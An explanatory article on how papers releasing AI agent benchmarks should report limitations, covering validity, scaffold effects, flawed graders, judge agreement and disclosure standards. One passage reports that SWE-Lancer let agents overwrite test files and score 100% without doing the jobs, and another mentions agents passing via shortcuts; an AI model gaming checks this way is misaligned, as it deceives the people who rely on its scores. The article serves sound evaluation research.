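# How papers that release AI agent benchmarks should report their limitations

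## What an agent benchmark measures and who uses the result

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare agents. SWE-bench, one of the best known, tests whether agents can fix reported problems in open-source software. τ-bench tests whether they can serve the customers of a simulated business such as an airline. A research team usually releases a benchmark with a paper that describes the tasks and gives the scores of current agents. The paper may also contain a limitations statement, which explains what readers cannot conclude from the results and why. The content of that statement should depend on how the score is produced and how much a reader must infer from the score to make a decision.

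### From task to score

A hypothetical benchmark might have 150 office-assistant tasks. In one, the agent must move Thursday's budget meeting to the first time next week when all four participants are free, and let them know. The task runs in an environment, in this case a simulated office with mailboxes, calendars and shared files for a fictional staff. The agent has tools to search mail, open a calendar, change an entry and send a message.

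A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and carries out the actions it requests. It sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request, for example to open a calendar. The scaffold opens the calendar, adds the contents to the model's input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scaffold, which it calls the harness, also controls how much of the earlier work the model still sees, when to retry a failed step and when to stop. For that reason, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats "an agent" as the model and the scaffold working together.

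When a run ends, a grader checks whether it passed. The grader may be a test, a comparison with a stored answer, or a second model that judges the result. For the budget meeting, a short program could check the calendar entry and a second model could judge the message to the participants. The score is the share of runs that passed, so an agent that passes 90 of 150 tasks scores 60%. If company announcements and newspapers repeat that score, it becomes the benchmark's headline number, which is the single score or trend that people outside the field associate with the benchmark.

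### Four inferences between the score and a decision

Suppose an office manager reads about the 60% and wonders whether to hand the staff's calendars to this agent. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that people often present benchmark results as direct measurements of capability when they are inferences, because treating a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is. The manager must infer that the grader passed the runs, that the agent did the tasks, that it has the ability, and that it will do this work well in the manager's own organisation.

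Educational testing relies on a similar chain of assumptions, which *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) describes using a framework by the measurement theorist Kane. An examiner assumes first that a score captures what the candidate did, then that it reflects performance across the whole test domain, then that test performance reflects real-life performance, and finally that the score is a sound basis for a decision. Any of these assumptions may be wrong, and good evidence for one does not make up for missing evidence for another.

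Even the modest claim that the grader passed an agent's runs needs a record of the runs and some evidence of reliability, which is how consistently the agent succeeds when it repeats the same task. Models give different outputs on different attempts. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts. In three attempts, it will pass all three about 42% of the time and at least one about 98% of the time. A paper could base its score on either rule, but a reader would be wrong to take a best-of-three result as the success rate to expect in everyday use.

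**The agent did the tasks.** This step needs outcome validity, which means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent did the task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in its checklist for benchmark builders. Outcome validity fails if an agent says it has moved a meeting, the calendar is unchanged, and the grader passes the run because it checks only the agent's message. Graders also fail runs in which the agent did the task. Anthropic reports that a grader failed its model Opus 4.5 on a flight-booking task after the model found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better result for the customer than the task's designers had foreseen.

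To infer from a benchmark score that an agent has the target ability, a reader needs the benchmark to have both task validity and construct validity. A task is valid if an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the target ability. Construct validity is the degree to which the whole benchmark measures the ability named in its paper. τ-bench shows how task validity can fail. Some of its requests are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and decline. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, also undermines the inference, because the agent may be recalling an answer that it could not have worked out.

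A benchmark's tasks can be sound and still be too narrow to support a claim about the agent. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) lists content validity, whether the test covers all the relevant cases, among the things to check, and holds that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. The office benchmark can support the claim that an agent can reschedule meetings in the simulated calendar, but its 150 tasks can't show that the agent is a competent office assistant, because none of them includes an angry client or an ambiguous instruction.

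The last inference is that the agent will do this work well here. This is a claim about deployment readiness, which means fitness for a particular use, with its real users, costs, errors and safeguards. It requires external validity (the result holds in other settings), predictive validity (the score forecasts results on the job) and some view of what is at stake. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) add in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a rule for making decisions from scores should reflect the actual costs and benefits, treat subgroups fairly and avoid harming the wider system. The inference can fail for ordinary reasons, for example if the manager's office keeps half its appointments on paper.

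The argument from a benchmark score to real-world consequences can also fail when every study behind it is sound. Reynolds (2026) observes in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that this argument usually moves from a model's answers on a benchmark to the output of a product built on that model, then to the work after a person has reviewed it, and then to the consequences. Evidence about one step may not connect to the next. A benchmark might show that an agent reschedules simulated meetings, and a separate study might show that office staff catch most errors in draft letters, but neither shows that staff would notice a meeting in the wrong week. Reynolds gives a real example from law, where vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucination (invented content) and a later evaluation found it on more than 17% of queries. The vendors based their claim on how they built the tools,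 not on a benchmark score, so the case illustrates a gap between steps but does not measure how often benchmarks lead people to overlook one.

### Why agents make the inferences harder

In a multiple-choice test, each question has one correct letter, and a program compares it with the letter the model gave. Readers are therefore seldom wrong about whether the model got a question right, though they can still be wrong about what the test measures.

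An agent's output is open-ended, so the grader has to accept every valid result and reject everything else. There may be two acceptable times for the budget meeting and many ways to word the message. Exact text matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Models used as graders are more flexible but also make errors. *WebForge* (2026), a paper on testing browser agents, cites a finding that GPT-4o agreed with human judges only 68% of the time on records of agents' web sessions. Newer models may judge better, but benchmark developers can only know that by checking their own grader against people.

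The environment may also change, and a task on a live website can become impossible overnight. *WebForge* cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from the web benchmark Mind2Web had expired within a year. How evaluators handle expired tasks matters as much as the loss itself. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), users of WebVoyager, a benchmark on live sites, each made their own repairs. The team behind the agent Browser Use dropped 55 tasks as "impossible", though many were only difficult, and the team behind another agent, Skyvern, made numerous tasks easier by rewriting them. Their WebVoyager scores therefore came from what were in effect different tests. A frozen copy of an office's software avoids this problem, but over the years it will look less and less like the software that offices use.

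An agent's score may depend heavily on its scaffold, but a reader who sees a model's name beside the score will naturally credit the model. Zhang and colleagues collect cases of the same model run with two different scaffolds. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34% with another. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with one and 55.4% with another, although both of those scores come from the leaderboard of a vendor, Morph.

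In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how reliable the rankings are on 22 agent benchmarks. They split the variation in scores into signal, meaning lasting differences between the systems or models being compared, and noise from the particular tasks and scaffolds. Their coefficient is signal divided by signal plus noise, so a value of 1 means the ranking would stay the same if the tasks and scaffolds changed. The coefficient ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most 0.097, because some models happen to suit some scaffolds, and that source of noise shrinks only as evaluators try more scaffolds. Many of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds to compare, so the individual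 estimates are rough.

However, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the scaffold had little effect on success in a careful experiment with three open-weight models, three scaffolds and 642 coding tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. The scaffold did affect token use, with the model Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per solved task in one scaffold as in another. Nine combinations are a small sample, and all three scaffolds are coding tools, whereas the 34-point gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 arose between a coding scaffold and a general-purpose one. The effect of the scaffold therefore varies widely, and readers can't tell how large it is from the score alone.

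### Who reads the results

Stanford HAI's *What Makes A Good AI Benchmark* (2024) drew on interviews with five groups that have a stake in benchmarks: policymakers, model developers, benchmark developers, model users and AI researchers. Journalists belong on the list too, because many people first see a benchmark score in the news.

Researchers use benchmarks to decide whether a new method beats the old ones and which problems deserve more work. The best evidence on this, and on how companies use benchmarks, comes from 19 interviews with practitioners in the United States, reported by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) in *More than Marketing?*. The sample is small and dates from 2024, and most of the discussion was about AI benchmarks in general. In academic work, a higher score was often enough to show that a method was better, and one interviewee said that a paper that fails to beat the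 benchmark will not get published. There is some evidence that benchmarks can support such comparisons. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a famous image-recognition benchmark, by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept the same ranking. Rankings can therefore remain reliable when absolute scores do not, at least until saturation, the point at which scores are so high that a benchmark no longer separates systems. With agents, a change of scaffold may also change the ranking.

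Developers use benchmark scores to check whether a new version of a model is better than the last, and engineers look for a mistake when a score drops suddenly. Developers also choose which results to publicise. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 benchmarks that 11 companies highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one company, which leaves outsiders few results to compare across companies.

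Buyers decide which products to try and adopt. The interviewees who worked on products could rule out a model because of a low score, but they did not decide whether to deploy one on a high score alone, and many built their own tests. Fortune (2025) describes the software company Salesforce building its own tests for sales and customer-service work. The article also notes that media coverage of new models often compares them by benchmark. Journalists have to decide, usually quickly, which system to describe as ahead and whether a new score is news. Aspen Digital has written a primer on benchmarks for journalists and policymakers.

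Officials decide which systems to regulate, fund or permit. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify AI models by risk. The paper advises officials to find out exactly what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

Some of these readers need more of the chain of inferences than others. A researcher comparing two methods under the same scaffold and grader may never need the fourth inference. The office manager needs all four and is the least able to check them.

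### Four views of what authors owe their readers

People who write about benchmarks differ over what benchmark authors are responsible for, though mostly in emphasis, and one person can hold several of these views. Some want authors to show that a benchmark is valid before claiming that it measures an ability. Others put disclosure first and want authors to report tasks, scaffolds, graders and results in a standard form. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviewed recommendations from 52 studies, found agreement that reporting is a weak spot in AI evaluation. Some think a simple headline measure is worth publishing even though some readers will misread it. One such measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which researchers predict that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Others hold that a decision to deploy needs evidence that no benchmark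 can supply, such as trials with the organisation's own staff, work and safeguards.

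## The view that authors should show validity before claiming an ability

The strictest of the four views is that benchmark authors may claim only what they have validated. Authors who call their benchmark a test of reasoning or of customer service must show that agents pass because they have that ability and fail because they lack it. Without that evidence, they should make a narrower claim, such as how often the agent left a simulated database in the expected state. The duty falls on authors because they choose the benchmark's name, which many people see without ever seeing its tasks. They also have the tasks, the grader's code and the records of the runs, so they can find faults that readers can't.

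### The argument against "general" benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made this argument before today's agents existed, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They objected to researchers treating ImageNet as a measure of general visual understanding and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, as a measure of general language understanding. The title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Like the museum, a benchmark is a finite collection put together by particular people, and Raji and colleagues argue that it cannot represent an ability that has no clear boundary.

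Much of their evidence concerns how the two collections were made. GLUE started from 30 proposals, gathered in an informal survey of its creators' colleagues and then filtered largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose, and 45% of its images came from the United States. No theory of language or vision determined what went into either collection.

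Raji and colleagues contrast this with the benchmarks of the 1980s for speech recognition and machine translation. Those benchmarks tested systems on jobs that people wanted computers to do, so the main question about validity was whether the test resembled the job. The "general" benchmarks kept the format of a shared dataset and a single score but did not correspond to any particular job. Companies then used the scores in marketing. In January 2021, Microsoft described its model's result on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues recommend building benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks and studying broader abilities by other means, such as error analysis and adversarial testing.

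### How often authors show validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, narrowed them down with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models.

Of these papers, 78.2% defined the ability they meant to measure. Reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so about four in ten papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted even a suggestion that the design captured what users want. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

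These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and most of the benchmarks in it do not test agents. But even if the coding contained large errors, there would still be hundreds of papers that named an ability and gave little reason to think they had measured it.

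Authors can often make a narrower claim instead. For example, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics. The problem is reading the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

Authors can also test whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named for. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and a reasoning benchmark should agree less closely with one that measures something else (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. The paper also compared three scoring formats, including multiple choice and a model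 acting as judge, and found that two benchmarks with the same format resembled each other more than two that tested the same concept.

One of their cases is BBQ, which companies often report as their only test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks.

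The overlap between reasoning and knowledge may also arise because models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most things, which Desai and colleagues did not adjust for. The two abilities may therefore be distinct even though current models gain them together. The 56 benchmarks also use only tasks with a single question and answer, so the study can't show how well the names of agent benchmarks describe what they measure.

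### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

For agents, the most detailed version of this view is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues. They listed 78 benchmarks that either had been used by eight large AI companies in model releases between January 2024 and March 2025 or had won conference awards, and they studied 17 that test agents. They based the checklist on good practice in these benchmarks, faults reported by other researchers, and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist has three parts.

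The first part covers task validity, with ten items on the tools, the environment and the implementation. Authors should clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and freeze the environment at release. They should supply a program that solves every task, to prove that the tasks are possible. They should also investigate odd results. For example, agents that pass only the hard tasks have probably found a shortcut.

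The second part covers outcome validity, and its items depend on the type of grader. If the grader searches the agent's answer for a key phrase, authors should check that an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer. If a model acts as judge, they need evidence of its accuracy and its agreement with people. If the grader inspects the final state of the environment, they should make sure it accepts every correct end state and checks for unwanted changes. In the office benchmark, the grader should accept either of two suitable times for the budget meeting and detect whether the agent deleted somebody else's appointment.

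The third part covers what the paper should report. Zhu and colleagues scored ten of the 17 benchmarks on every applicable item, and the last column below shows the totals.

| Item | What authors should report or provide | Benchmarks that met it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| R.1 | At least part of the data, openly released | 10 |
| R.2 | Open code for running the evaluation | 9 |
| R.3 | Protection against contamination, such as a private test set | 3 |
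| R.4 | A plan to update the tasks over time | 1 |
| R.5 | How the target ability relates to what the benchmark measures | 10 |
| R.6 | Whether the benchmark evaluates models or whole agents | 10 |
| R.7 | Steps taken to prevent, find and correct flaws | 8 |
| R.8 | The likely effect of unavoidable flaws, in words | 6 |
| R.9 | The likely effect of unavoidable flaws, in numbers | 3 |
| R.10 | Statistical significance, such as confidence intervals | 1 |
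| R.11 | Guidance on reading the results in light of the flaws | 2 |
| R.12 | Results for a baseline other than AI, such as human experts | 6 |
| R.13 | Results for a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing | 1 |

All ten papers explained how the target ability related to the measurement (R.5). Yet the team found task validity flaws in seven of the ten benchmarks, outcome validity flaws in seven, and reporting gaps in all ten. Authors can therefore describe what they mean to measure and still fail to measure it, which is the main reason to ask for evidence as well as a definition.

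The totals show that flaws are common but give little indication of how serious they are, because a benchmark is counted as flawed if it misses a single item. MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions as tasks, is one of the seven with task-validity flaws only because its instructions don't state the versions of tools such as Python. The paper also reports that 80% of the benchmarks fail to acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. Yet in the item scores, six of the ten earned credit for discussing the effect of their flaws, although the scorers called two of those discussions insufficient. The experiments are needed to see how far flaws distort scores.

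### Scores that were too high or too low

An agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks because some tasks contain impossible requests. Including these requests is reasonable, since a good airline agent has to refuse some customers, but the grader doesn't check refusals properly. It compares the final database with the expected one and, for some tasks, checks the agent's replies for required text. When a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket, the database should stay unchanged and no text is required. An agent that never responds therefore passes, just like one that looks up the ticket, reads the policy and explains the refusal.

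The agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%, which is 17 or 18 passes on the section's 50 tasks. Of those tasks, 19 were impossible and 31 were possible. If all of the passes came from impossible tasks, the agent completed none of the possible ones, and if none did, it completed about 56% of them. A reader cannot tell from the score alone which is closer to the truth, and an airline would make very different decisions in the two cases.

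τ-bench also reports how often agents pass a task on every one of several attempts, but the do-nothing agent scores 38% on this measure too, however many attempts it makes. Another trivial agent, which outputs the whole database, scored 40%. The retail section had the same weakness to a lesser degree, with the do-nothing agent scoring 6% and the one that outputs the database scoring 9.6%.

In the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Kang (2025), one of the checklist's creators, reported that the do-nothing agent also beat a later reasoning model from OpenAI, and that every leading AI lab had used τ-bench. The benchmark's developers could have found the fault by running an agent that returns nothing, which takes almost no effort.

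Flaws can also make agents look worse than they are, so readers can't correct for them by assuming that scores are too high. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its tasks in the Chrome browser use live websites. Its graders check for particular elements in a page's code. After the release, changes to some websites' layouts, addresses and functions broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered the score of the best open-source agent of the time by 28 percentage points on that section. That is about the largest error the broken tasks could cause, since they made up 28% of the section, and weaker agents probably lost less.

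The other errors range from slight to total:

- **KernelBench** asks agents to write small programs for graphics processors and tests them on random inputs. The inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout, so faulty programs passed. Further tests showed that the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points in one large set.
- **SWE-Lancer** uses paid freelance programming jobs. Agents could overwrite the files that contained the tests, so an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs.
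- **WebArena** tests agents on copies of websites and overstated performance by between 1.4% and 5.2%. In one task the correct travel time was 63 minutes. The agent answered with two legs of 45 and 8 minutes, which add up to 53, and the judging model accepted this.

SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with human-checked tasks, also counted some incorrect fixes as correct. An error of a few points, as in WebArena, matters little to someone choosing between agents whose scores are far apart. The errors in τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are large enough to make some agents' scores meaningless.

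Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench during its development. The benchmark, which some of them built, tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One grader gave credit for signs of an attempted attack whether or not the attack had worked, and agents could satisfy another through a shortcut in the test setup. Repairs reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points, which cybersecurity experts confirmed. This is good evidence that the checks can find serious faults before release, but weaker evidence of how well they would work for a team that did not write the checklist.

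### Judges and simulated users

The checklist includes an item on how well a judging model agrees with people. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that the field as a whole has neglected this kind of evidence. The simplest measure, the percentage of cases in which two raters agree, can mislead. Suppose that people judge that an agent failed 90 of 100 runs. A judge that fails every run without reading it agrees with them 90% of the time. Statisticians therefore use measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

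κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect. For the judge that fails everything, kappa is 0, because the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 0.9.

Caban examined 55 papers on the evaluation of agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure. Five of the 55 had no ratings of their own to check, and Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the share in the whole field may be lower. Caban also estimates that about 80% of the papers misuse or omit such measures, but this figure is much less reliable. Estimates from the four raters, Caban and three language models, ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%, and their agreement on the question (0.549) was below the minimum of 0.67 that Caban recommends even for exploratory work.

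Many agent benchmarks don't use a judge. Their grader is a fixed rule that gives the same verdict every time, and measures of agreement between raters cannot detect its mistakes. Caban gives the example of a rule that checks an answer about the capital of France for the word "Paris" and so passes "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" on every run. Finding such errors requires comparing the rule's verdicts with human ones. Caban cites a study by Gurram that did this for a text-matching grader on a different benchmark. The grader's kappa with each of two people was 0.049, while the two people's kappa with each other was 0.835.

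Some benchmarks, including τ-bench, also use a language model to play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on τ-bench's retail tasks. The same GPT-4o agent had a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This 8.9-point difference came entirely from the choice of customer model, and a difference that large between two agents could easily be reported as news.

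The researchers then replaced the simulated customers with real people on 18 tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent never completed with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%. The averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the agent succeeded with only 39.0% of people. On tasks it had never completed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8%. Some of the gap on these tasks would appear even with a perfect simulation, because the agent may have failed all five simulated attempts by chance.

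The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% of tasks) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulated customers predicted the results less accurately for the first group. A company with customers in both groups would learn neither fact from the benchmark score. The study covers one agent and one benchmark, so the sizes of these gaps may differ elsewhere, but it gives authors a good reason not to describe simulated customers as if they were real.

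Caban combines these problems in one formula. If V₁ is the validity of the tasks, V₂ that of the simulation and V₃ that of the judging, each between 0 and 1, the validity of the whole evaluation is at most V₁ × V₂ × V₃. With losses of 30%, 20% and 25% at the three stages, the limit is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42. The formula assumes that the losses are independent, and Caban presents it as a way of thinking rather than a proven theorem.

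The formula is a useful reminder that several moderate problems can combine into a large one, but its results depend heavily on the inputs. For τ-bench's retail tasks, Caban uses a V₁ of 0.62, which comes from the airline section, where 38% of tasks are impossible. In the retail section, 6% are impossible, which would give a V₁ of 0.94. Multiplying by Caban's V₂ of 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English gives 0.55 with the first value and 0.83 with the second. The product also doesn't show whether an error raised or lowered scores. The broken websites in OSWorld lowered them and the silent refusals in τ-bench raised them, but both reduce the product.

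### What validation costs and what it cannot fix

One objection to this view is that validation is slow and expensive, and some kinds are. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most of their nine groups, each for 35 to 40 minutes, or more than 200 hours of participants' time for 18 tasks. They used only GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, partly because newer models might have seen the tasks in training. By the time the results appeared in 2026, companies had replaced that model several times. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end H200 processors to compare 56 benchmarks.

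Other checks take less work. To validate the judging model in *ClawTrack* (2026), a system for evaluating agents step by step, three experienced people scored 50 turns on four criteria. The judge's agreement with them (a kappa of 0.851) was close to their agreement with each other (0.874). Fifty turns is a small sample, but it is far better than no comparison. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), another paper on evaluating agents, reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 between its judge and a human rater, but it counts ambiguous cases as agreement, which can only raise the figure. Sharing data may also reduce the work of validation. Desai and colleagues released their scores, so researchers with a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks it resembles.

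Authors who can't validate a broad claim can make a narrower one without extra work, so the view doesn't require a study with hundreds of people before anyone may publish a benchmark, which would be unreasonable. τ-bench could report success with simulated customers and leave real customers to later studies. But a narrower claim doesn't fix a faulty grader. If the grader passes an agent that never replies, the score is misleading however narrowly the paper describes the ability. Every team should therefore at least run a trivial agent and compare a sample of the grader's verdicts with human judgement.

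A different objection is that better evidence may not change how people use benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) points out that high scores bring companies prestige and public trust, and that growing awareness of benchmarks' flaws has not made them less important in marketing. It concludes that technical repairs alone will not solve the problem. Authors do control what they claim in their own papers, and the requirement to show validity can apply only to those claims.

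The hardest problem is that some flaws will remain however much effort authors put in. A finite set of tests cannot rule out every faulty program, and a judging model will sometimes be wrong. Both papers that offer checklists accept this. Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to meet every item, and suggest that authors publish the completed checklist with an explanation for each item they skipped. Zhu and colleagues write that avoiding all flaws is sometimes not feasible. In those cases, they want authors to describe what they did about the flaw, estimate its effect, if necessary from a sample of tasks, and tell readers how to interpret the score. They demonstrate this with an example report for the database benchmark BIRD. The rule that authors may claim only what they have validated is therefore not entirely sufficient, because readers also depend on authors to say how large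 the error from unavoidable flaws is likely to be. In the item scores, only three of the ten benchmarks got credit for doing so, one of them because the scorers had found no unavoidable flaw to measure.

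## The view that authors should disclose their methods in a standard form

Authors who can't prove what their benchmark measures can still describe exactly how they produced the scores. People who hold this view prioritize that description. If every release states the same facts in the same places, readers can judge whether a result answers their question. They can also notice a missing fact more easily than they would in ordinary prose.

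Suppose one company reports that its agent passed 60% of the office tasks and another reports 50%. The first company counted a task as passed if the agent succeeded in any of three attempts, and the second allowed only one. The second agent may well be better, but readers can tell only if both companies state how many attempts they allowed.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe trying to cite one model's score on SWE-bench Verified and finding two reports whose scores differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code but still didn't know which score to use. The two teams had used different scaffolds, and the maintainers of the official scaffold had since changed its version label. Neither team had acted unreasonably, but both had left out facts that readers needed to compare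 the scores.

### From datasheets to benchmark cards

The first standard disclosure forms in AI covered datasets and models. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which a dataset's creators record where the data came from and what it contains. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do and where it performs poorly.

Later work applied the idea to benchmarks. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, from defining the tested ability to naming a contact person. It found that 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results, and 14 reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of statistical uncertainty. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for describing a benchmark's goal, data, scoring method, known limitations and the out-of-scope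 uses that would misrepresent it. STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers the chemical and biological evaluations that AI companies describe in their model reports.

### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

None of these forms was designed to record a single agent run, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote one that was and used it to audit twelve well-known papers. Eight of the papers introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. The other four introduced older benchmarks without agents, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Each paper received 1 for a field it disclosed, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none, and its score was the average across the fields that applied. Full marks would mean that a competent reader could try to repeat the run, whether or not the benchmark was a good test.

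| Field | What authors should state | Mean, 8 agent papers | Mean, 4 older papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Benchmark version, tasks used, grader version | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold | Version, instructions to the model, tools, stopping rule, software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Model, sampling method, number of attempts, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
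| Failures | Number of failures of each kind, by task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Most of the agent papers described the scaffold and tools, often in an appendix, and most reported how the model chose its output. None identified the exact software environment. Several gave the label of a Docker image, which is a packaged copy of an environment, but the image's owner can later attach the same label to a different image. Moghadasi and Ghaderi want authors to publish a digest instead, a code computed from the image's contents that changes whenever they do.

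None of the eight agent papers reported how many tokens or how much time or money it took to run the agents. Without these figures, a reader may be unable to tell whether a score came from one attempt per task or from the best of a thousand. The AgentBench paper scored highest, at 0.70, partly because it counts failures by type, such as invalid actions and runs that reached the limit on turns. The SWE-bench and GAIA papers scored lowest, at 0.20. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers. They therefore expect software that records the facts during each run to help more than stricter peer review.

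Twelve famous papers can't show what is typical, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the audit a pilot. One person scored each paper once, using only the abstract and code repository in the case of OSWorld and MLE-bench. Some of the scores also look inconsistent. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both state the sampling method and number of attempts but omit the software that ran the open-weight models, yet SWE-bench received 0.5 for model settings and AgentBench received 1. The older MBPP benchmark got full marks on cost for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got zero despite reporting a similar figure.

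The gap between agent papers and older ones is therefore uncertain. Removing the scaffold field, which applies only to agents, would lower the agent average slightly, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the field pulls the average down. The findings on missing digests and running costs are firmer because they depend less on where the auditor drew the line between partial and full disclosure.

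Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) found similar omissions in a larger audit of 55 papers in a related area, systems that run language models in several stages. Of these papers, 75% lacked controls on randomness and 61% lacked records of the intermediate steps.

### How Evaluation Cards works

The facts that readers need may be scattered across places such as the benchmark's paper, a leaderboard and a company's announcement. *Evaluation Cards*, released in June 2026, combines such records and displays them on a public website. It is a project of a coalition of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*.

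The designers began with 52 papers that recommend ways to evaluate AI or report the results. Two reviewers independently classified each recommendation, for example by the stage of evaluation it concerned, and a third settled disagreements. The designers also interviewed people who run evaluations or use them in policy work. The paper's abstract reports ten interviews, but its appendix reports twelve and lists the interviewees, seven in technical roles and five in policy roles. The designers found them through their own contacts, and seven of the twelve were in North America. The list includes no journalists and nobody in the office manager's position, so the interviews are weak evidence of what those readers need.

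Each score on the website has an address with five levels: the benchmark family, the composite (a group of benchmarks reported together), the single benchmark, the split (a part of the test, such as one subject) and the metric. For example, one record from Stanford's HELM project contains GPT-4o's mean score of 63.4% and its scores on five benchmarks, including 71.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The software separates this record into six entries. It files the MMLU-Pro score with other organisations' results on that benchmark and labels the mean as a summary, which keeps the mean out of the overall rankings. Readers can follow the levels from a headline score down to the measurements behind it.

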